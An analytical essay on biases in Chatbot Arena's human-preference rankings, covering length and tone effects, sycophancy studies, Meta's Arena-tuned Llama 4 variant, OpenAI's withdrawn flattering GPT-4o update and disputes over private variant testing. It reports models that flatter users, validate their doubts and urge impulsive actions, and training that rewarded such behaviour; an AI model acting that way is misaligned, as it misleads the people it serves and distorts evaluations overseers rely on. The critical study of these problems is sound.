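Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does.

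Tone mattered much less once the regression also included length, formatting and the strength of each model. The weights were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Cheerful wording helped more than the emojis that often came with it, which had a weight close to zero. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

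A sample answer that LMArena published with the analysis shows how hard it is to isolate tone. A user says that Sally, a girl, has three brothers who each have two sisters, and asks how many sisters Sally has. The model tells the user there was no need to say Sally is a girl, then answers seven. The correct answer is one. The classifier labels this reply "negative", and most people would vote against it, but only partly because of its tone. If models are often unpleasant and wrong in the same answer, the regression's estimate of the effect of tone will include some of the effect of the errors.

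### Errors that read well

Style control does not account for whether an answer is true. This matters if voters miss mistakes, as the 2024 comparison with graduate students had suggested many do. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji produced deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and AI judges compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

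Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments on different qualities, including accuracy, instead of one overall choice. The AI judges became noticeably better at penalising false statements, but the crowd's judgments did not improve significantly. Asking about accuracy can't help raters who don't know the facts and don't look them up, so adding an accuracy button to Arena presumably wouldn't help such raters either.

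Style control does not correct this kind of error. It removes the average advantage of a long answer, but a false answer and a true one of the same length and layout have the same four counts. If the false one sounds more certain, any votes it wins for that reason still count toward the model's score.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is harder still to correct for because it depends on what the user believes. An answer that endorses a business plan is sycophantic if the plan is bad and the user is proud of it, but the same words may be sound advice to someone else. Sentiment control can catch gushing praise, but its classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it counts calm agreement with a mistaken user as neutral.

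In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in the data that companies train on. They had an AI model label the features of each answer in about 15,000 pairs from a public collection of human comparisons, then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. They also found that people, and the reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

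The raters in that collection compared answers because they were asked to, whereas more recent experiments studied people discussing their own lives and opinions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

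Rathje and colleagues (2025) found similar results for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so a voter can choose an answer because it agrees with them while sincerely believing it is the better one.

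These results support the critics' strong reading more directly than the length coefficient does, because the answers people rated higher left them measurably worse off. However, the experiments did not use Arena's votes. The typical Arena visitor votes after a single exchange, and a request for a Python function contains no opinion to agree with. Sycophancy may therefore affect far fewer battles than length does, though it could do more harm in those, since people ask for personal advice in order to act on it. LMSYS's public log of battles from 2023 and 2024 contains no text, so nobody can use it to count such cases.

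### One score for voters who disagree

Even perfectly informed voters would leave a problem, because they want different things. A vote records which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose three equally large groups use Arena, and each answer has a value to them on a scale from zero to ten:

| Voters | Value of model A | Value of model B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
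| Holiday planners | 6 | 5 | A |
| Students | 6 | 5 | A |
| Nurses checking a dose | 1 | 9 | B |
| Average | 4.3 | 6.3 | A wins 67% |

Two groups of users mildly prefer model A, and the third urgently needs model B. Model A therefore wins two battles out of three and leads by 120 points, although model B is worth more to the average user.

The outcome changes if voters are less consistent and each chooses with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for these values. The holiday planners and the students, who see little difference, pick A 73% of the time, while the nurses almost never do. A wins just under 49% of battles, and B leads by 9 rating points. Some of the information about how strongly people feel comes from the inconsistency of their votes, and it is lost when they always vote for the answer they like slightly more.

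In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a method that trains on comparisons can fall short of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of that highest satisfaction to what the method achieves. For voters who choose consistently, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially with the voters' consistency or even without limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compared. These results are worst-case proofs, not measurements of any real chatbot.

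Nash learning from human feedback, the method that achieves the lowest distortion, also trains on human comparisons. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time in direct comparisons with any rival, without first reducing everyone's choices to a single score. So this argument counts against the way RLHF and DPO combine preferences, and a laboratory could address it without giving up preference training.

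Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability as a fairness test for leaderboards. A top-five list fails if more than a fifth of users prefer the same excluded model to all five. For a list of k models, the limit is 1/k of users, and a fair ranking should pass at every length. In experiments on data derived from Arena, the Bradley–Terry ranking could violate this condition, while the researchers' own method came much closer to meeting it.

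The mathematical guarantee for that method is loose. When it selects a single list, the neglected group is guaranteed only to stay below roughly 16/k of the users, which is no restriction for a top ten (k = 10). The method does better in experiments than the proof guarantees, and the practical case for it depends on those results. It also needs somewhat more than k comparisons from each sampled user. In LMSYS's log of 1.8 million battles, each voter identifier accounts for fewer than four votes on average, so Arena would have to collect considerably more comparisons from some visitors.

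Arena has instead added more leaderboards. It says it introduced eight in November 2025 for occupational fields, including medicine, law and mathematics, and another for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. In the example above, model B would rank first on a medical leaderboard. Separate leaderboards help when people's preferred model depends on the subject, but not when two people ask the same question and one wants a brief answer while the other wants encouragement.

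### Voters who became harder to please

The voters also change. If they had grown more demanding, they might have stopped rewarding polish, which would weaken the critics' case. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, measured how their standards changed between May 2023 and August 2024. It used 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, either because the developer had published a fixed version or because anyone could download the finished network. Any change in how people voted on such a pair must have come from the voters, their requests or the website.

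For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn prompts in English, and it rose in each of the seven most common languages, so harder questions do not account for the increase. Changes to the website and in who was voting do not account for it either. Among 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. New arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier arrivals had been. An identifier stands for a network address, not a person, and Arena's visitors are volunteers with an interest in AI, so the exact rate may not apply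 to the general public.

The ranking of the models barely changed. Voters rejected more answers outright, but when they chose one answer over the other in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often in August as in January.

A relative ranking doesn't measure this kind of dissatisfaction. The average model in Arena's battles gained 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, but the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. A developer who looked only at rejections of an unchanged model would think it had deteriorated. The researchers propose keeping a set of unchanged models in the battles and using them to measure the shift in standards. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise in a given model's rejection rate fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

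The published length coefficients suggest that voters did not become harder to impress with style as they became pickier, though the log can't confirm this. Length had a weight of 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, when the regression also included tone. The two figures come from different sets of battles and features, so comparing them could miss a small change.

### How far the first step holds

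The defenders argue that people are supposed to like the products they use. LMArena says that understanding human preference is a critical part of evaluating AI systems designed for people, and presents style and sentiment control as ways to see what that preference consists of. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and a frightened patient may need a kind tone as well as correct information, so a leaderboard that removed all effects of presentation would not measure how well a chatbot serves its users.

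ChatGPT-4o ranked first in 2024 with and without the correction for presentation, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second, so presentation did not decide who led. Ren and colleagues found that votes also follow measured capability to a substantial degree. Style alone does not explain GPT-4o-mini's wins either, since some came from Claude refusing to answer.

The critics' case is stronger for models of similar ability. A length effect of 43 points is large enough to reorder most of the leading models, and better content can't explain all of it. The votes may also barely reflect abilities that everyday requests don't require. Scale AI found that models with extended thinking, which work through a problem before answering, did not consistently beat the same models without it. This could mean that voters overlook better reasoning or that most conversations don't need it.

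The strong reading of the first step therefore holds for close contests, but since style control became the default, it describes the votes better than it describes the ranking. If a developer makes all of a model's answers longer, the model will still win more battles, but style control will remove most of that gain from its score. It won't remove what the model gains by sounding confident or agreeing with the user. A laboratory that trains a reward model on raw comparisons gets no such correction unless it makes its own, so its model can learn to be long-winded as well as agreeable.

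## Spring 2025: Llama 4 and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Two incidents in April 2025 gave outsiders an unusually clear view of companies training models for approval. Meta advertised the Arena score of a Llama 4 version tuned for conversation, but customers got a different version. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Arena was central to the first incident and had no visible part in the second, so comparing them helps separate the leaderboard's influence from that of a company's own users.

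### The model that came second

On Saturday 5 April Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. To show how well it performed for its price, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) cited "an experimental chat version" with 1417 points on Arena. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added a correction because he had missed the mention of an experimental version and assumed that the ranked model was the released one.

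The Decoder reported that several testers found Maverick did much better on Arena than elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt Meta recommended. According to AI News, Meta said it had "optimized" the version ranked on Arena "for conversationality".

On 7 April the Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle denied a wider rumour that the company had trained its new models to do well on particular benchmarks while concealing their weaknesses, according to a news report quoted by the blog Birchtree. Meta was less combative about Arena itself. It told The Verge that it experimented with all sorts of versions, which heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls somewhat evasive. It described the ranked model to TechCrunch as "a chat optimized version we experimented with".

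By 8 April, LMArena had responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". It promised to tighten its rules, released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and began adding the downloadable version to the site.

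The statement criticised Meta's labelling but not the tuning itself. Later that spring LMArena defended such tuning. It said it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had many other developers, and that it was "a positive thing" if testing and data helped models suit the preferences of millions, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants in those tests.

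The Decoder reported in an update that votes had placed the released version 32nd by 12 April. Older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked higher. At the end of the month, the released version was 35th.

### What the tuning added

The published battles give an impression of how the experimental version of Maverick wrote, but they contain no prompt that both versions answered, because the released version had not yet joined the site. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi used the battles to write instructions for winning on Arena, the first of which was to praise the user. The Decoder suspected that Meta had tuned the model to give detailed, well-organised answers with clear formatting.

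The rankings provide a check on these impressions. When The Decoder looked at them with style control switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. If its only advantages over the released version had been longer answers and tidier formatting, style control should have lowered it much further, to around the released version's 32nd place. The comparison is rough because the two ranks come from different days and style control may have moved other models too, but it seems to have removed only a small part of the experimental version's gain.

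Tone probably accounts for some of the rest, since the experimental Maverick also fell when Chen and colleagues corrected for it. The model may also have been better in ways that users would endorse on reflection, such as understanding casual requests. Outsiders couldn't easily check this with ordinary tests of knowledge or coding because Meta had not released that version.

### What people at Meta said later

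On 29 April, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive about Maverick's 35th place on Arena. Zuckerberg answered that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He called Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great model that was nowhere near the top. He also said that optimizing too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant. Willison's quotation from a Meta speaker is from this answer by Zuckerberg.

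This is the kind of evidence needed for the third step of the entrenchment claim, since the head of a large developer says that his company trained toward leaderboards. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to belittle a ranking in which his model stood 35th, and calling the tuning easy made the low rank look like a choice. His admission that it hurt the product is more credible, because he conceded a mistake that Patel had not asked about. He still planned to rely on human preferences. Meta would now go by the value that users reported and by their "revealed preferences", meaning what they actually chose to do, and would collect both from an assistant with almost a billion monthly users instead of from Arena's visitors.

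The released Maverick was not tuned for Arena, but it still had preference training. Meta's launch post describes three stages of post-training: a light round of imitating good answers, reinforcement learning on prompts selected for difficulty, and a light round of direct preference optimization (DPO) to address remaining problems with response quality. Meta kept the first and last rounds light because it had found that too much of either restricted exploration during reinforcement learning and lowered accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics. To lighten the first round, the team discarded more than half of the examples as too easy. It discarded 95% for Behemoth, a much larger model still in training.

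While Meta was preparing a special version for Arena, it was limiting one form of preference training in its main recipe for the sake of reasoning. This is evidence against the fourth step, that a laboratory pursuing votes neglects methods that votes do not reward. It does not refute that step, because Meta did not say which rewards it used in the reinforcement-learning stage. If those rewards came largely from a reward model trained on human choices, Meta had moved preference training to another stage without reducing it.

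In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and criticised Meta's AI division on several counts, as The Decoder describes, so he was not a neutral source. But Meta's own launch post confirms that it used a separate model for at least one benchmark.

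His account is hard to reconcile with Al-Dahle's denial, although picking the best model for each test is a different offence from training on the test. If the team did choose a different model for each of several benchmarks, Arena was only one of its targets, alongside tests with checkable answers. That would suggest the temptation came from publishing scores at a launch, whatever the scores measured.

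### The update that OpenAI withdrew

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Willison recorded that GPT-4o reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5, after the late March 2025 update. OpenAI released the next update on 24 and 25 April.

Complaints about flattery followed quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two post-mortems, that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit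 the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The problem came from training, as OpenAI had changed the model itself as well as its instructions. Interconnects observes that most of the supposed improvements concerned personality. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher training data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

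An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal keeps giving exactly the same scores. Suppose the total is a weighted average, with a share w for the thumbs signal:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs score | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total at w = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total at w = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

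Training favours the candid answer while w is below one third and the flattering one above that. Two changes that each took a fifth of the weight from the primary signal would therefore look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make training favour the flattering answer. OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company has not published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

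OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more generally that the company erred by focusing on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad plan and later regret acting on the plan, but the thumbs-up stays in the training data.

### Why the checks failed

OpenAI examined the update in several ways before releasing it.

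| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing specific, since none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |
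| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial was less independent than it appears. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up and then used thumbs-up as one measure of the trial's success, so the training itself made a good result more likely. Users' choices between two answers resemble Arena battles, except that only OpenAI can see them. If users preferred agreeable answers, that preference would have affected the training and the trial in the same direction.

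OpenAI chose the quantitative results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". According to the second post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

A New York Times investigation in November 2025 gave a more critical account. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, a candidate known internally as HH did best in the user trial because people came back to ChatGPT more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved the release.

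The two accounts conflict on whether the warning was specific. OpenAI had an interest in remembering the warnings as vague because it was explaining its own mistake, while some former employees may have had an interest in remembering them as clear. In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the doubts of the people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour. OpenAI emphasised that users liked the model, while the Times emphasised that they returned to it. A company can want users to return for commercial reasons even if the conversations do them no good.

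The trouble also began before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation. Users had already encountered the tendency, so the thumbs signal can't have created it, though it may have made it much worse.

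OpenAI announced a long list of changes in response:

- It would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, and adjust its training to steer models away from sycophancy.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a release even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment.
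- Volunteers would be able to try some updates early, and users would be able to choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI kept using thumbs ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. It corrected the way it used preferences and gave its staff a veto over the result. By November, The Star reported, OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, but it was unclear whether this would slow its growth.

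### How much the leaderboard added

OpenAI does not mention Arena in either post-mortem, and the ratings, trials and return visits that favoured the update all came from its own product. It is uncertain what OpenAI would have done without Arena, because the company had held second place there a month earlier and presumably wanted to stay near the top. But the commercial motive of pleasing customers was enough reason to release the update.

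Product feedback can reward behaviour that Arena votes can't. A ChatGPT user may return every day to a model that remembers earlier conversations, and OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. If a chatbot keeps a lonely person talking for months, its maker sees higher usage, but this doesn't help the chatbot win an Arena battle that ends after one answer. A company's own usage data may therefore influence sycophancy more than Arena votes do.

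Unlike private data, Arena gave Meta a score it could publish beside its competitors' on launch day. When Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's benchmark was the value users got from its assistant, Patel objected that nobody could compare this with other models. A public score allows that comparison, but it also gives developers a reason to build a model solely to be scored. If Zuckerberg is right that the released Maverick had no such tuning, the tuning distorted the ranking and the advertisement more than the product. OpenAI's update changed the product people were using.

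The public ranking also made Meta's tactic easier to catch. Anyone could try both the ranked model and the downloadable one, and within about a week LMArena had published battles, criticised Meta and ranked the released version 30 places lower. No outsider could inspect OpenAI's user trial, and the public learned about HH only seven months later. A leaderboard's defenders can fairly argue that such problems would be harder to notice if companies relied entirely on private preference data.

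Both companies also had unusually many users. OpenAI could collect plenty of ratings from a trial on a small fraction of its customers, and Meta could turn to its own assistant as soon as Arena became an embarrassment. A young company with few customers has no such substitute, so Arena's votes may shape its training far more. Meta and OpenAI both responded to their public failures in April 2025 by looking for better evidence of what their users wanted. This makes it doubtful that Arena's prestige is what keeps preference training in place at the largest developers.

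## The dispute over private testing and selective submission, 2025–2026

By mid-April 2025 the public knew that Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena, but not how many other versions it had tried there first. At the end of the month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by thirteen authors, put the number at 27. It also argued that Arena let a few large companies test many variants in private, publish only the best score and collect far more of visitors' prompts than other developers did.

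Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes on Arena, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The researchers disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting a model. In October 2024 Cohere submitted Aya Expanse, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The team noticed that it appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models did. When they asked the organisers about this in November, they learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. Cohere would benefit from rules that favoured smaller developers, so the claims that outsiders can check deserve more trust than the paper's harsher passages, such as its description of the leading laboratories' conduct as "a new low for the AI research field".

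The audit covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Reiter (2025), a language-technology researcher who took no part in it, found the results discouraging because Arena was one of the two leaderboards he respected most. He thought it predicted real-world usefulness better than multiple-choice tests, but was probably also easier to game. He added that a high ranking now brought in significant money, especially from investors.

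### Counting the private variants

Arena's public data leave out battles with unreleased models, so the researchers collected their own. Between January and March 2025 they gathered about 5,800 battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model named the same company in answer to several prompts, they attributed it to that company. They found 27 variants from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The Decoder gives Amazon's total as seven.

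The method is approximate because a model can name the wrong maker. The period also ended just before the Llama 4 launch, so it covers Meta's busiest testing and may understate testing by companies that were between launches. However, LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

The researchers suspect the practice began earlier. On 14 November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini regained the lead a day later. The researchers argue that nobody develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once.

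*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing of many variants as an "unstated policy". LMArena rejects this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and it is right about the testing itself, because LMSYS had told developers in a policy published on 1 March 2024 that they could test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

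LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large laboratories tested more because they built more models. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI had tested. The researchers counted four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, all of which they had submitted themselves for the study.

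These numbers make it hard to argue that LMArena shut Cohere out once Cohere knew about private testing. It is less clear whether other small developers knew. The researchers suspect many did not, because they found no private models from academic laboratories. However, university groups may have had nothing to test in those three months.

### What luck adds to a score

An Arena score contains some random error because it comes from a limited number of votes. A company that tests several variants and keeps the one with the highest score therefore tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each score comes from a representative sample of battles, and choosing the best result breaks that assumption.

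The top model in November 2026 had a margin of error of ±10 points, or a standard error of about 5. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with that precision, and the errors are normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or about 10 points, too high.

The researchers' simulation produced much larger gains. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for testing 10 variants, a figure that The Decoder repeated, while the main text gives about 50 points for testing 20. The best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87, so the simulation would have to assume a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second.

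LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same criticism, that the result depends entirely on a spread the researchers chose. LMArena ran its own simulation of identical submissions, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. For a model that wins half its battles against opponents of known strength,

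standard error in points ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The highest of 50 errors is on average 2.25 standard errors above zero, or about 14 points, though ties would lower this somewhat. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's later policies, the standard error rises to 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

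The researchers also tried selective submission on the real site. In March 2025 they entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the two were identical. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release.

| Submission | Higher score | Lower score | Difference | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
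| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1069 | 1052 | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1097 | 1059 | 38 | 9 |

LMArena objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the researchers had left these margins out although LMArena had supplied them. The May 2025 version of the paper includes them, at around 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. This is compatible with the researchers' point that ordinary chance can move a model past four competitors, but it means the test is not evidence of anything unusual about Arena.

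The 38-point gap between the versions is about 2.2 times its standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so voters probably did prefer one version.

LMArena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and a variant's luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones. A score calculated only from the new votes would not be inflated by that luck. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the error shrinks gradually. A 10-point overestimate falls to 5 points when there are as many new votes as old ones, and to 2.5 points when there are three times as many.

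### What selection adds

Fresh votes do not remove a real difference between variants. A company usually finishes development with several candidates that differ in their last stages of training, as the researchers point out, and each may be better at different tasks. Suppose the true Arena scores of 27 candidates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each test again has a standard error of 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²) = 20.6. If the company releases the variant with the highest measured score, its lasting gain over an average candidate is

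2.0 × 20² / √(20² + 5²) = 39 points

| | 27 equally good variants | 27 variants that truly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the best variant in the private test | 10 points | 41 points |
| Part that fresh votes remove | 10 | 2 |
| Part that lasts | 0 | 39 |

A model with a 39-point lead over an average candidate wins about 56% of its battles against it. A gain of that size can lift a weaker family of models above a stronger one. If one company tests 27 candidates that average 1200 points, its best should have a true score of about 1239. A competitor that submits one model at random from candidates averaging 1220 would finish 19 points behind.

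The 20-point spread is an assumption, since nobody outside Meta has published the scores of its 27 variants. The variants may also have differed in size and purpose. The 39-point gain is relative to choosing a variant at random, which no company does. A developer whose own tests already favour the answers that voters like would gain less from Arena.

LMArena does not regard this lasting gain as a distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7* criticises the researchers for confusing luck with real differences between models, and says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" LMArena also answered the researchers' paper in a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, which called such optimization "a positive thing". A company that makes 27 variants and keeps the one voters like most is optimizing for preference by selection, and can do this without a reward model or training on votes.

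Whether that is good depends on why voters prefer the winner. Suppose, for illustration, that a variant's appeal has two independent sources: how useful its answers are, with a standard deviation of 16 points across variants, and how confident and flattering they sound, with a standard deviation of 12. When the company picks the variant with the most total appeal, the expected gain splits in proportion to the squares of the standard deviations, so about 25 of the 39 points come from usefulness and 14 from manner. The released model is more useful but also more flattering, and the score does not separate the two gains.

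The lasting gain from selection matters more to the entrenchment claim than the luck does. Luck makes the ranking wrong for a while but gives a company no reason to train differently. Selection changes which model people get, and the count of 27 variants is evidence that at least one large developer had the opportunity to select on a considerable scale. However, a company can choose among finished variants without taking money or staff from research into other methods.

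### Who receives the prompts

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. When a company runs its model on its own servers, it receives every prompt visitors send to it. Developers whose models run elsewhere had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models. The researchers estimated each developer's share from the number of battles its models had played.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
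|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8% of appearances in Chatbot Arena battles, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, so two developers may have received the same prompt.

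LMArena complained that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. The two sides were using different definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, a stricter category than open-weight. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Open models therefore appeared often, but that 38.6% was split among 124 models, while OpenAI alone had more than half as much.

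Part of the imbalance came from Arena's choice of which models to show. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that the largest companies often had several of them. Arena's scoring formula corrects for unequal numbers of appearances, so the practice need not bias the scores, but it still gave the leading companies more prompts to learn from.

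A company can also gain data by testing private variants that it never intends to release. When the researchers increased the number of Cohere's variants on the site from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Old prompts are more useful when new ones resemble them. The researchers examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month eliminated 20% of the prompts on average. About 7% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical wording. LMArena says around 70% of prompts each month are new, which it thinks makes them impossible to plan for.

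Both sides' figures suggest that a developer would gain little from memorising answers. But knowing what kinds of prompts to expect would still help. In a public sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt kept out long documents. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a company with recent data would have anticipated the increase. It might have responded by improving its model's Russian, which would have raised its score and helped Russian speakers.

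### Training on Arena data

To test how much a developer could gain from such data, the researchers took a base model with seven billion parameters, which Cohere uses for its Command family, and trained three copies to imitate example answers. Each copy received the same amount of training but a different proportion of examples from Arena battles. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection, which covered following instructions, several languages, mathematics and programming.

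They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge, and tested each copy's knowledge on MMLU.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. By the formula for Arena scores, that rise equals about 204 points. The researchers regard the result as a lower bound because they did not try to find the best mixture or settings, and because they believe large companies have five to ten times as much data.

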